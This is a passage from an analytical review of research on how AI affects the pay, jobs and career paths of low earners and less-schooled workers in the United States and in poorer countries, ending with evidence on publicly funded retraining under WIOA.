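The most striking evidence of losses among low earners comes from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management. The paper compares average pay after inflation in 321 occupations in 2015–2022 with 2023–2025. It counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure of observed AI use. Only 11 occupations, with 5.8 million workers, meet that threshold, including customer service representatives, data entry keyers and computer programmers.

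Using a difference-in-differences method, they estimate that pay in exposed occupations grew 6.7% less than in others after 2023. The estimated loss was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% in service occupations, with no significant effect in the highest-paid quarter. Overall employment did not change significantly. Taken at face value, these figures are the opposite of what Althoff and Reichardt forecast.

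The estimates depend heavily on the choice of cut-off, although Edlich and Slok describe them as robust. When they move the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4, the average loss shrinks from 6.7% to 1.9%. At 0.6 it is 1.7% and no longer statistically significant.

The evidence for the service figure is even weaker, and Edlich and Slok advise caution about it. At most one of the 11 exposed occupations, medical transcriptionist, could count as service work. None is a blue-collar job, so the 0.5 cut-off could not have produced the paper's estimate for blue-collar workers. The estimates by type of work may therefore use the full exposure score, which runs from 0 to 1. If so, 24.3% is the loss for a hypothetical job in which people use AI for everything, and a restaurant host, with a score of 0.07, would have lost about 1.7%.

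Timing is also a problem because pay in many low-wage jobs rose quickly after the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. Suppose cooks' pay was 100 until 2020 and 110 from 2021 onwards, while customer service pay stayed at 100 throughout. Cooks' pay would then average 102.5 from 2015 to 2022 and 110 afterwards, a rise of 7%. The method would count that as a 7% relative loss for customer service workers, even though nobody's pay had changed since 2021.

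The occupation figures in Edlich and Slok's own appendix show no such gap after 2022.

| Occupation | Observed AI exposure | Change in average pay after inflation, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | +3.2% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | −1.5% |
| General office clerks | 0.45 | +3.0% |
| Receptionists | 0.43 | +3.6% |
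| Cashiers | 0.08 | +3.1% |
| Construction labourers | 0.03 | +3.0% |
| Farmworkers | 0.02 | +2.8% |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.01 | +3.6% |

These workers' pay rose by similar amounts whatever their exposure to AI, except among medical transcriptionists, a tiny occupation. The pay of computer programmers, who earn far more, fell 6.1%.

Other research also points to small effects. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found no relationship between AI exposure and pay growth since autumn 2022 across 205 occupations. The ADP payroll records and the Danish study showed little or no effect on pay.

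An average of zero could still include losses in some jobs. An automated summary on the website AllMind, apparently covering the same 205 occupations, reports that exposure slowed pay growth by 0.28 percentage points where experienced workers earn no more than beginners, and raised it slightly where they earn much more. That would fit the expertise argument and be bad for less-schooled workers in jobs where experience adds little to pay, but the source is weak and the effect is small.

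Flat pay does not yet contradict either model, since both describe changes that take years. In an earlier version of their paper, Althoff and Reichardt (2025) estimated that about 8% of the predicted long-run shift in occupations' shares of total wages had happened by mid-2025. Average pay by occupation can also hide the gains of workers who move to better-paid occupations. If a cleaner earning $15 an hour becomes an office clerk earning $18, her pay rises 20%, but the clerks' average pay falls if the others earn $20.

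## Low- and middle-income countries

Most adults with very little schooling live in low- and middle-income countries, and relatively few of them have jobs that appear in payroll records or online advertisements. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people and more than half are self-employed, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Many work informally, meaning without a registered contract or social insurance. In Bolivia, Honduras and Peru, more than two-thirds of workers are informal, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026).

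### How low pay and informal work change the effects

Employers in poorer countries have less reason to buy robots because pay is lower. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 a year and does the work of two people. It saves an employer $40,000 a year if each worker costs $30,000, but adds $14,000 to annual costs if each worker costs $3,000. Factories in poorer countries can still lose orders to factories abroad that use robots. Software is often cheap enough to replace even low-paid office staff, but few people with very little schooling do office work.

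AI can also lower informal workers' incomes without putting them out of work. A street trader has no employer to dismiss her, but her income falls if people who have lost office jobs set up stalls next to hers. Few informal workers have unemployment insurance, so few can afford to stop working. The damage is likely to appear in their earnings rather than in the unemployment rate.

Self-employed workers keep the whole gain from using AI well and bear the whole loss from following its bad advice. To use AI, they need a phone, a network connection and usually the ability to read its answers.

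### Exposure in 135 countries

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) estimated exposure to generative AI in 135 countries that together have about two-thirds of the world's jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO) published their study, *Disruption without Dividend?*, as Working Paper 166.

The estimates start from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. The ILO and a Polish research institute had scored how far AI could automate each task, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and an AI model. Each occupation has an average score and a measure of how much its tasks' scores vary. If all ten of a data entry clerk's tasks score about 0.7, the average is high and the variation small. AI could do most of that job, so the study treats jobs like it as at risk of automation. If an office manager has five tasks at 0.7 and five at 0.1, the average falls to 0.4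 and the variation is much larger. AI could take over some of those tasks while the manager keeps the rest, so the study treats such jobs as open to assistance.

Gmyrek and colleagues applied these scores to each country's mix of occupations. They had detailed records for 50 countries, and where a country's figures were too coarse, they filled in the missing detail with data from a similar country. About 32% of jobs in high-income countries were exposed in one way or the other, compared with 15% in low-income countries. The study was a background paper for the World Bank's report. The table gives the headline figures from the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

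| Share of jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Open to substantial assistance | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Most of the difference is in automation, largely because poorer countries have fewer clerks. Jobs open to assistance are not necessarily safe.

In every group of countries, exposure rises with schooling. Among occupations that pay less than the national median, the study found only the mildest kind of exposure, in jobs such as driving, selling and handicrafts. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households had exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. In upper-middle-income countries, women were more likely than men to be at risk of automation (10% compared with 6%). In low-income countries, the figure was below 3% for both.

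### The internet gap

Workers in jobs that AI could assist gain nothing from it if they are offline. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore added data on internet access for 49 countries with 43% of the world's jobs. Where surveys had not asked about access, the researchers used a model to predict it from characteristics such as age, schooling and occupation. The model's predictions matched known answers 83% of the time.

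| Group | Share with internet access |
|---|---|
| Workers in jobs open to assistance, all 49 countries | 85% |
| Graduates at risk of automation, low-income countries | 72% |
| Workers in exposed jobs, Mali | 10% |
| Car, taxi and van drivers, Guinea-Bissau | 7.8% |
| Shop assistants, Guinea-Bissau | 4.3% |
| Shop assistants, Poland | nearly 100% |

Only 12% of jobs in Mali are exposed to AI, and a tenth of the people in those jobs are online, so about 1.2% of Malian workers could use AI in an exposed job. Across the 49 countries in the data, 66.9 million workers have jobs that AI could assist but no internet connection. That total is probably too low, because the data cover few of the poorest countries.

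Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that AI may cause losses in poorer countries before it brings gains. Most of the office workers it could replace are already online, while many of the shop assistants and drivers it could help are not.

The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. The surveys mostly recorded whether a household had the internet or whether a person used it outside work. That is weak evidence about a receptionist's risk of losing her job, because a clinic can install AI to answer its phone whether or not she is online at home. Her own connection would matter much more if she were a self-employed shopkeeper, who would have to use AI on her own phone.

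Internet access alone is not enough for people to adopt AI. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The World Bank points out that adoption differs 36-fold between the richest and poorest groups, although exposure differs only about threefold. Everyone in the comparison was already online, so something else must be limiting adoption, such as cost, language or weak reading.

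Small companies' use of AI is closer to that in rich countries. In the World Bank's 2026 survey of six developing countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 20% of firms had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. Even among Nigerian firms that keep mainly handwritten records, 21% used AI in some form. But the survey covered only registered firms with at least five employees, which leaves out most of the workforce. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) estimates from records of Claude conversations that nearly all the value AI creates in developing economies comes from a small group of professionals.

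### The same job title, different tasks

A task list based on Polish jobs may describe a secretary's work less accurately in Accra than in Warsaw. To check this, Gmyrek and colleagues used surveys of what people do at work in 46 countries. People in occupations exposed to AI used computers less, did less analysis and did more physical work in poorer countries than in richer ones. When the researchers predicted exposure from these tasks instead of job titles, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the country ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

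The usual scores therefore probably overstate how much generative AI can harm or help workers in poorer countries today. However, many of the surveys date from 2012 to 2016, and a secretary who kept paper files then may use a computer now.

### A model of informal work

If AI replaces formal employees in these countries, many of those workers will probably end up in informal work. Montes-Rojas and colleagues examined this with a model of a typical Latin American economy, so all their results are simulated.

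In the model, formal firms employ workers and buy AI from abroad, while informal businesses use only labour. People move between the two until pay is equal. The effect of a 1% cut in the price of AI depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with AI when AI becomes cheaper. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to wages leads firms to use 1.5% more AI per worker.

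Cheaper AI also lets formal firms produce more, which creates jobs. It raises household incomes too, and people spend part of that income on informal services. Because of these gains, formal employment shrinks only if the elasticity is above about 1.35. The table shows the simulated changes summed over 20 quarters, in thousandths.

| Simulated change | AI replaces workers easily (elasticity 1.5) | AI mostly works alongside them (elasticity 0.8) |
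|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Pay | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

These effects are tiny, partly because the price cut is small and only about 12% of it remains after five years. A lasting fall in the price of AI could have larger effects. Informal work grows in both columns, and by more than formal work. Since half of all work in the model is informal at the start, the informal share rises slightly even when AI creates formal jobs.

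The model does not show which column is closer to reality. Nobody has measured the elasticity directly for Latin America, and the range that Montes-Rojas and colleagues consider plausible, 0.8 to 1.6, includes values above and below the threshold. The model also leaves out much of the harm because it assumes equal pay. In the model, a bank clerk who becomes a street vendor earns as much as before, but in La Paz the clerk would probably earn less.

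### Call centres and outsourced office work

Observed data show little displacement in poorer countries as a whole. The World Bank's report describes a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for jobs that AI can replace fell sharply in high-income countries. The fall in low- and middle-income countries was much smaller and not statistically significant.

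The clearest exceptions are in work that companies in rich countries send abroad, which employs more than four million people in India and 1.3 million in the Philippines. In South Asia, job advertisements for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*. Across all the jobs most exposed to AI and easiest to replace, the relative fall was about 20%. Hiring slowed more at the local branches of multinationals than at purely local firms. The World Bank suggests that multinationals can move automated work across borders more easily, though they may also have adopted AI sooner.

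Job advertisements measure openings rather than employment, and higher interest rates or weaker foreign demand could also have reduced hiring in call centres. But a World Bank (2026) presentation also reports that, as South Asian outsourcing firms adopted AI, their exports surged while younger workers with upper-middle skills lost jobs.

People with very little schooling seldom work in call centres, and only about 7% of South Asian jobs are both highly exposed to AI and easy to replace. But exposed jobs as a whole make up 22% of the region's jobs and 42% of its wages. If the people in exposed jobs earn less, the cleaners, cooks and drivers who work for them may lose income too.

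AI could also prevent new jobs from being created. In rich countries, office work gave many women their first route into paid employment. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which poorer countries never develop many such jobs because AI does the work from the start.

AI could instead send more office work abroad if it helps foreign staff match the quality of domestic staff's work. Experiments with American and South African workers, reported in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Research* (Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade, 2025), suggest this could happen. But *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms that adopted an AI coding assistant did not shift programmer hiring towards India. Hiring there may even have slowed slightly more than at headquarters.

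### Online freelancing

Freelance websites let researchers observe individual contracts across borders. Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, studied a large platform on which 91% of transactions were international, with most buyers in rich countries and most workers in developing ones. They had an AI model rate how well AI could replace a person in each of more than 2,700 skills. They then used difference-in-differences to compare higher- and lower-rated skills before and after ChatGPT's release.

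For a skill with average exposure to AI, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34% and the number of active workers by 35%. Betai and Chen found no such effect in developed countries. The 34% is relative to a hypothetical skill in which AI can do none of the work. Since even the lowest-rated skills scored above zero, any two real skills differ by less than the full scale implies.

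Freelancers who stayed on the platform won 37% fewer jobs, but each was worth 41% more on average. Together these give:

0.63 × 1.41 ≈ 0.89

Their total earnings were therefore about 11% lower, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between workers grew, as the top 1% increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

Most of the affected skills, such as coding and translation, require a good education and usually English. But typing, copy typing and word processing, which don't require a degree, were also among the most exposed. Someone who reads poorly could do little of this work even before ChatGPT.

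### Data labelling and other work that AI creates

Developers pay people to label the data that AI models learn from, for example by marking the pedestrians in a street photograph. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that online platforms distribute these small tasks around the world and that the work has become a source of income. The World Bank finds that data entry and analysis make up a larger share of AI-related job advertisements in low- and middle-income countries, excluding China, than in rich ones. Advertisements exclude labellers whom platforms pay by the task, so they are a poor guide to labellers' numbers or earnings.

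Some data labelling requires little reading once a person has learned the task. Marking pedestrians in images mainly takes good eyesight and patience, though the instructions are often written. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is correct requires much more reading. As models take over the simpler labelling, the remaining work may be less suitable for people with little schooling.

AI also creates manual jobs in factories, mines and construction. Low- and middle-income countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia, supply about a third of the world's exports of goods needed for AI, such as chips and electronics. These industries employ more people with little schooling than software companies do. But the export figures measure the value of goods, not the number of workers, and chip factories may need relatively few people.

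### Export factories and robots abroad

Factories in poorer countries can lose work when companies in richer countries adopt robots. Suppose a factory abroad assembles a part for $4 and ships it to the United States for $1.50, for a total of $5.50. If assembling the part by hand in the United States costs $12, the work stays abroad. If robots reduce the American cost to $5, it becomes cheaper to assemble the part there, and the foreign workers lose the order even though their wages and methods have not changed.

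Betai and Chen cite a 2020 study by Faber as evidence that robots have brought some manufacturing back to richer countries in this way. The overall effect does not have to be negative, because an American factory that sells more with the help of robots may also buy more parts and materials from abroad. Assembly workers benefit only if the extra orders are for goods that workers like them make.

Future robots could matter more than generative AI for people with very little schooling, since far more of them work in fields and factories than in offices. In a World Bank model, exposed jobs make up about 25% of employment in low- and middle-income countries in 2035 if AI improves moderately, and more than 50% if it also becomes good at routine physical work. Both figures describe what AI could do, and low wages would still discourage many employers from using it.

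### Advice for farmers and small traders

A farmer or trader who employs no one could still gain from advice that used to require an expert. The World Bank expects AI to help farmers make better decisions about crops, but better decisions do not guarantee higher incomes. If advice raises every local farmer's harvest by 10% and the extra supply lowers prices by 8%, revenue rises by only about 1%, and the cost of extra fertiliser could easily exceed that gain. A trial that measures only harvests would not show whether farmers' incomes rose.

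The Kenyan trial of an AI adviser for small businesses measured revenue and profit, and owners who were already struggling ended up worse off. Training may help. The World Bank reports that in a trial with start-ups in middle- and high-income countries, owners who learned how other firms had used AI adopted it more and almost doubled their revenue. But founders who win a place on a start-up programme are very different from market traders who left school at ten, so the result may not apply to those traders.

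### People who cannot read

These studies of exposure, job advertisements and freelancing do not give separate results for people who cannot read. The ILO's estimates distinguish people with no schooling, but some people in that group can read, and some people who attended primary school cannot.

Even the data on reading at work are weak. In the surveys that Gmyrek and colleagues used for poorer countries, an average of 38% of people did not answer the questions about reading, so the researchers predicted how much people read from how much they used a computer. This method would underestimate the reading done by a warehouse worker who checks paper delivery notes all day but never uses a computer. The surveys also covered only towns and cities, and the analysis left out skilled farm workers.

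The Argentine experiment on AI and schooling provides no evidence on workers with little schooling, because everyone in it had finished high school. Spoken AI is more promising than text-based AI for people who cannot read, but many people in poorer countries own a basic mobile phone rather than a smartphone. A service that works through an ordinary phone call could reach them if it works in their language.

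## Moving up without a degree: the jobs that connect low pay to better pay

Workers without a degree often reach better pay in steps, each time taking a job that uses skills they practised in the last one. For example, a cashier who is good with customers may move to a call centre. If AI leads the call centre to hire fewer people, she loses a route to better pay, but employment figures for cashiers would not show this because her own job has not changed.

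### Skills that carry over to the next job

Blair, Debroy and Heck (2021), in *Skills, Degrees and Labor Market Inequality*, measured how much such moves depend on shared skills. They used the O\*NET database, which rates the importance of 35 skills in each occupation from 1 to 5, and defined the distance between two jobs as:

distance = √[sum over skills of (importance in new job − importance in old job)²]

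The skill distance between retail salespeople and customer service representatives is about 2.3, equivalent to a difference of 0.4 points in every skill. People often move from retail sales to customer service, which paid about 10% more on average in the 2010s, or $17.60 an hour compared with $16. Across all occupations, if the skill distance between two jobs is 10% greater, about an eighth fewer workers move from one to the other.

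Workers with and without degrees moved between similar jobs about equally easily. But moving to a better-paid job that required skills well beyond those of the old one was much harder for workers without a degree than for graduates. According to Blair and colleagues, the gap between the two groups was no smaller where employers were short of staff, which suggests that employers overlook capable people. The method assumes, however, that workers have only the skills their current job requires. A graduate working in a shop may have others, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in skill.

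The study covers people who finished high school but have no bachelor's degree, so it leaves out those who never finished high school. Blair and colleagues found that when workers without a degree moved to better-paid occupations, the new job on average required more reading, writing and every other skill except service orientation (looking for ways to help people). This suggests that these routes are hard for people with low literacy, with or without AI.

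### Gateway occupations and their exposure to AI

Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that campaigns against unnecessary degree requirements, has used job changes to sort occupations into three types. Origin occupations are low-paid and easy to enter, destination occupations pay better, and gateway occupations share skills with both. The classification draws on 130 million job changes over ten years, estimated from a government household survey, according to *Written Testimony of Justin Heck, Opportunity@Work* (Heck, 2026), prepared for a US Senate hearing in July.

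Some gateway occupations are outside offices. An earlier list of 51, in Opportunity@Work's *Navigate with the STARs*, included licensed practical nurses, welders and machinists as well as customer service representatives. Industrial robots threatened jobs of this kind before AI did, reducing the number of jobs for machinists and welders in the areas that adopted them.

*How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, April 2026), a joint study by Opportunity@Work and the Brookings Institution, combined the three types with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. It counted the top quarter of occupations as highly exposed.

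| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Workers without a degree in highly exposed occupations | 15.6 million of about 70 million |
| Those of the 15.6 million who are in gateway occupations | nearly 11 million |
| All workers in highly exposed destination occupations | 12.9 million, about a third of destination workers |
| Pathways from gateway to destination occupations that are not highly exposed | 51% |

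About 60 million Americans work in gateway occupations, which have led workers to better jobs, and 37 million of them (62%) have no degree. Nearly 11 million of those 37 million, or about 30%, are highly exposed to AI, compared with about 14% of workers without a degree in all other occupations. Six occupations, many of them clerical, account for almost 8 million of the 11 million.

The pathway figure sounds more alarming than it is. If 30% of gateway jobs and a third of destination jobs are highly exposed, and the two are unrelated, the share of pathways with at least one highly exposed job is:

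1 − (0.70 × 0.67) ≈ 53%

That is close to the 49% in the study, so a pathway probably counts as highly exposed if the job at either end is. In many of those pathways, the gateway job may have low exposure. The figure also seems to count pathways rather than people, so a pathway that few workers take would count as much as one that many take.

The workers in these figures are not mainly people with little schooling. For example, most customer service representatives without a degree have attended college. For a cashier with less schooling, a gateway job is more often a goal than her current job.

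Few workers without a degree move towards better-paid occupations in any given year. Heck and colleagues count more than 23 million such moves over ten years, or about 3% of these workers each year.

### From cashier to sales or human resources

Cashiers have low observed exposure to AI, but customer service representatives are among the most exposed workers. A cashier who moves to a call centre practises speaking, persuasion and critical thinking, which can later qualify her to be a human resources assistant or a wholesale sales representative. Heck and colleagues name sales representatives among the destination occupations that are also highly exposed.

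Heck describes two ways AI could block this path. The better-known is a fall in the number of gateway jobs. Five of the ten largest occupations highly exposed to AI are gateways, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for all five to decline over the next decade. Suppose a call centre hires 30 people a year, ten of them former cashiers. If it cuts hiring to 18 and the share of former cashiers stays the same, only six cashiers a year will move up.

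AI can also leave the job in place but remove what people learn from it. If AI answers the calls and the representative only monitors it, she no longer learns to calm an angry customer. She may not find out what she has missed until she applies for a sales job years later. Heck thinks this lost learning could matter more than job losses, but offers no measurements of it.

The best available evidence suggests that workers can learn from using AI. Customer support agents who had worked with AI suggestions kept some of their extra speed when the AI was down. But those agents dealt with every customer themselves, so we can't tell from this result whether workers would also learn in a job where AI handles most of the calls.

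AI could also make gateway jobs easier to reach. Heck and colleagues suggest that it could help computer support specialists and tax preparers learn their jobs faster, which would narrow the skill gap between those jobs and lower-paid work. In Blair and colleagues' data, occupations that were 10% closer in skills had about 16% more movement between them. Movement into the better jobs would rise that much only if employers still wanted as many people in them, and forecasts of pay differ because of the same uncertainty.

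The April study identifies which paths to better-paid jobs could close, but it does not measure whether fewer people have taken them since ChatGPT appeared. The closest evidence is from Dominski and colleagues, who found that most of the young people without a degree missing from exposed occupations would have entered without already having a job, rather than by switching from another one. This suggests the problem is more with getting a first or next job than with moving up from a low-paid one, although some of the missing entrants may have been low-paid workers, such as cashiers, who were between jobs.

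### Who could cope with losing an exposed job

Two workers with equally exposed jobs may be very differently prepared to lose them. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, call this preparedness adaptive capacity. They measure it for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the American workforce, using four facts about the people in each:

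- median savings and other easily sold assets, minus unsecured debt
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations
- how densely packed with jobs their local areas are
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The second of these takes the most calculation. For each occupation i, Manning and Aguirre compare its skills and activities with those of every other occupation j:

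transferability = Σⱼ [jobsⱼ × similarityᵢⱼ × (1 + growthⱼ)] / Σⱼ [jobsⱼ × (1 + growthⱼ)]

The measure uses the government's growth forecasts for 2024 to 2034. For example, an economy might have only two occupations besides clerk, each with 100 jobs. A clerk's skills have a similarity of 0.9 to those needed in the first, which is forecast to shrink by 20%, and 0.5 to those needed in the second, which is forecast to grow by 20%. The clerk's transferability is (80 × 0.9 + 120 × 0.5) / 200, or 0.66. It would be 0.70 if neither occupation grew or shrank, so skills that suit a shrinking job count for less.

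Manning and Aguirre then express each of the four components in standard deviations from the average and take their mean. If an occupation is 1.0 below average on savings, 0.4 below on transferability, average on location, and 1.0 above average on its share of older workers, which counts against it, its mean is (−1.0 − 0.4 + 0 − 1.0) / 4 = −0.6. The final score is a percentile, so if 15% of Americans work in occupations with a lower mean, the score is 15.

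Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, ranked by Eloundou and colleagues' scores, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt to job loss, because many are professionals with savings. But 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity, and 86% of these are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The table shows some of the highly exposed occupations with the lowest capacity.

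| Occupation | Exposure score | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 0.58 | 11 | 170,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 0.59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 0.50 | 15 | 157,000 |
| General office clerks | 0.50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 0.62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.58 | 30 | 965,000 |

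General secretaries, general office clerks and medical secretaries make up more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million. Payroll clerks are also on the list, though Heck and colleagues give payroll as an example of work that receptionists can move into. A receptionist who has made that move may still be badly placed if AI takes over payroll work.

The total is sensitive to method. Another version of the study, also by Manning and Aguirre, for a University of Chicago Press book, gives 3.3 million instead of 6.1 million. Moving general office clerks from the 22nd percentile to just above the 25th would alone remove 2.5 million people from the total. The finding that vulnerable workers are mostly clerical is firmer, because it holds under many ways of building the index.

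The index scores occupations, so a 30-year-old secretary with savings gets the same score as a 60-year-old secretary without any. It gives the four components equal weight, though they may not matter equally. It also leaves out literacy, which could determine whether a displaced clerk or warehouse worker can complete an online job application.

A deeper problem is that the evidence behind the index comes mostly from isolated job losses. A secretary whose employer closes can apply to other offices. But if AI reduces demand for secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks at the same time, the jobs that suit her best will be scarce, and her transferable skills will help her less than the index implies.

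Heck and colleagues count 23 million workers without a degree in occupations with low adaptive capacity, meaning they would struggle after losing a job. Only about 3.5 million of them are also highly exposed to AI. The other 19.5 million are more threatened by robots, a recession or competition from former office workers than by a chatbot doing their own tasks.

### What workers lost when earlier jobs disappeared

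When computers and robots took over routine work, many Americans without a college education moved into service jobs, and many people in areas with new robots left the labour force. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that the most important factor in the decline of routine jobs was a change in how often young people entered and left them. Falling recruitment of beginners is therefore not unique to AI.

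In *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, Cortes reports that men who stayed in shrinking routine occupations had slower long-run wage growth than men who left, even those who left for less skilled manual work. The men who left may have been more ambitious or more capable, so this does not show that everyone who stayed would have gained by leaving.

The best long-run estimate of the losses comes from Sweden. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) compares people who in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank sharply with similar people in other occupations. From 1986 to 2013, those in the shrinking occupations earned 2 to 5% less in total. The lowest-paid third of workers within each shrinking occupation lost 8 to 11%, equivalent to two to three years' pay over the 28 years. This suggests that averages hide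 much larger losses among workers in a weaker position, although the lowest-paid workers in an occupation are not necessarily those with the least schooling.

Swedish workers had strong unions and generous public support for finding new work. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in American data, though those estimates are less precise. An occupation can also shrink gradually as people retire and employers stop hiring, which is much easier on workers than sudden dismissal.

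People who lose their jobs abruptly tend to fare worse. Equitable Growth's *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* describes a study of people in Washington State who lost jobs during the Great Recession. Five years later, their earnings were still down 16%. Some of the research that Manning and Aguirre review finds losses lasting 15 to 20 years.

Studies disagree about whether more educated workers lose more or less pay after losing a job. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, wages fell by 20% for displaced workers with a bachelor's degree and only 3% for those who had not finished high school. A Swedish study found smaller earnings losses among the more educated. These findings can both be true, because workers near the minimum wage have little pay to lose but may spend longer out of work, and wage figures leave out the months without a job.

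A displaced worker's next job strongly affects her later earnings. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which displaced workers who moved to more demanding occupations caught up within seven years with what they would have earned had they kept their jobs, while those who moved to less demanding ones never did. Technological change makes moves to less demanding occupations more likely. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New openings in a worker's old occupation often require skills she lacks, so she takes a lower-paid job that uses the skills she has.

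A Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026) similarly found that people who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and had earnings losses more than 3% larger. They tended to move into more routine jobs, which later technology may also take over. None of these American estimates is specific to workers with little schooling.

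### Displaced workers since 2023

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) has the newest American figures on people who lost a job after at least three years with the same employer. Of the 3.3 million who lost such jobs between 2023 and 2025, 66.1% were working again in January 2026, almost the same share as two years earlier. Former sales and office workers were about as likely to have found work (69.2%) as former service workers (65.2%). If AI had already made displaced clerks much harder to employ, the rate for sales and office workers would probably have been lower, though that group also includes sales staff whom AI may have affected less.

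The pay figures are more worrying. Among people who had lost a full-time job and found another, only 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. These figures cover workers in all occupations and at all levels of schooling, and a general slowdown in hiring could explain the decline without AI. The survey also leaves out people who kept their jobs but didn't move to better ones, such as a cashier who never got a call-centre position.

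## Publicly funded retraining in the United States

An American cashier or office clerk who loses her job can get free help at an American Job Center. Much of that help comes through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal law that funds job-search help and retraining. Most people who use WIOA services are less-schooled workers, and clerks and cashiers are among the most common trainees. The program's records are therefore the largest source of evidence on what retraining does for such workers, though they include schooling but not reading ability.

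### What WIOA offers and who gets training

Anyone can use a job centre's computers and job listings. Staff also give one-to-one help, such as assessing a person's skills and planning a job search. Training is the most expensive service, and a caseworker has to approve it. *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?* (Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that trainees usually receive a voucher for a short occupational course, often at a community college. Its data come from the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) programme, which WIOA replaced in 2015 with few substantive changes.

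About 500,000 people a year enter the programmes for adults and for dislocated workers. Most of those in the adult programmes live near the poverty line, and dislocated workers have lost a job or are about to. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, report that around 200,000 of the 500,000 get training vouchers, which cost about $2,500 each, or $500 million in total. The government spends 50 times that total on Pell Grants, its main grants for college students from low-income families.

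A far larger group gets only job-search help. Jacobs and Canedy analysed more than 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023, each covering one person's time in a programme. Only about 5% of the records included any training. The share is low mainly because four-fifths of the records come from the Wagner-Peyser employment service, which helps people look for work but does not train them.

By their counts, 60% of participants had a high-school diploma or less, twice the share among American workers, and 17% had no diploma. People without a diploma seldom go on to training. They made up only about 5% of the adult trainees in Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*. Teenagers still at school account for little of the gap between 17% and 5%, since they are about 4% of participants. Andersson and colleagues also found that people who had finished high school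 or started college were more likely to get training than people with less schooling.

Some courses probably require a diploma, and choosing a course takes a lot of reading. Jacobs and Canedy cite research that counted more than 75,000 eligible programmes, with no comparable figures on their results. A Level 1 reader could not reliably compare several course descriptions. Basic education or English lessons were recorded as the type of training in only 1.7% of cases, but these records leave out the separate adult literacy classes that WIOA also funds.

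### Pay after training

Hyman and colleagues used a matched comparison, without random assignment. They paired each of 108,215 trainees with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Both members of a pair left their programme in the same year and had worked in the same broad type of occupation, with a similar level of AI exposure. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on age, sex, race, schooling, location and other characteristics.

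The study counts an occupation as exposed if it scores above the median on a 2017 measure of how well machine learning could do its tasks. The most common exposed occupations among trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. This version, published in August 2025, uses data from 2012 to 2023, most of which predate ChatGPT. The score tracks routine office work, so the results for the earlier years mainly describe people whose jobs ordinary software could threaten.

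The table shows average earnings per quarter in 2010 dollars. The last two rows divide the same trainees by the job they were training for.

| Trainees | Earnings before the programme | Gain over matched workers afterwards | Gain as a share of earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aiming for more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
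| Aiming for less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

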